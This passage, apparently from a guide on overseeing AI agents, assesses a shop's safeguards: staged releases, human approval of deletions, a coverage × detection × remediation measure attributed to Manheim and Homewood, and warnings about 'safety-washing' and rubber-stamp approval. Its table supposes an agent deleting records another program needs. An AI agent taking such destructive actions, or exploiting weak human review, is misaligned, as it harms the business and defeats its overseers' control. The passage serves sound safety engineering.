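| Ways it can fail | Rare faults, silent defects and faults that appear only under heavy load | Habitual approval, or deletion of records that another program needs |
| Review plan | Release a harmless fault each month and time the rollback | Plant a dangerous request each month, and review the process whenever the agent, its permissions or the workload changes |

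Filling in the form can reveal risks that no safeguard covers. In this example, neither safeguard would reliably catch a change that charged some customers twice. The shop could compare payments with orders every night and refund any overcharges. Nobody would need to react quickly, because customers can get their money back the next day.

The form does not show how well a safeguard works. Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure for cases where nothing better exists:

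coverage × detection × remediation

Suppose that the staged release covers 70% of the faults the agent might cause, detects 80% of those, and lets the company correct 90% of those it detects. The company would then correct about 50% of all the faults. If the engineer reviews every dangerous deletion but recognises only 14% as dangerous, as in the experiment with paid testers, the approval step prevents at most 14% of them. This measure gives all faults equal weight, so the shop should calculate it separately for failed orders and for the permanent loss of records.

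Manheim and Homewood say that a team should also argue, with evidence outsiders can examine, that its safeguards are sufficient for the risk. Stating that there is a human in the loop is not such an argument. In their view, controls that a team adopts without defining the risks or measuring the results are "safety-washing", which can add to the harm by giving false assurance.

An accurate form can also become out of date when people change how they use the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain. The car would no longer be safe if the operator started using it to transport children. Similarly, if the shop's agent began to make 50 approval requests a day, it would break one of the conditions the engineer's approval depends on.
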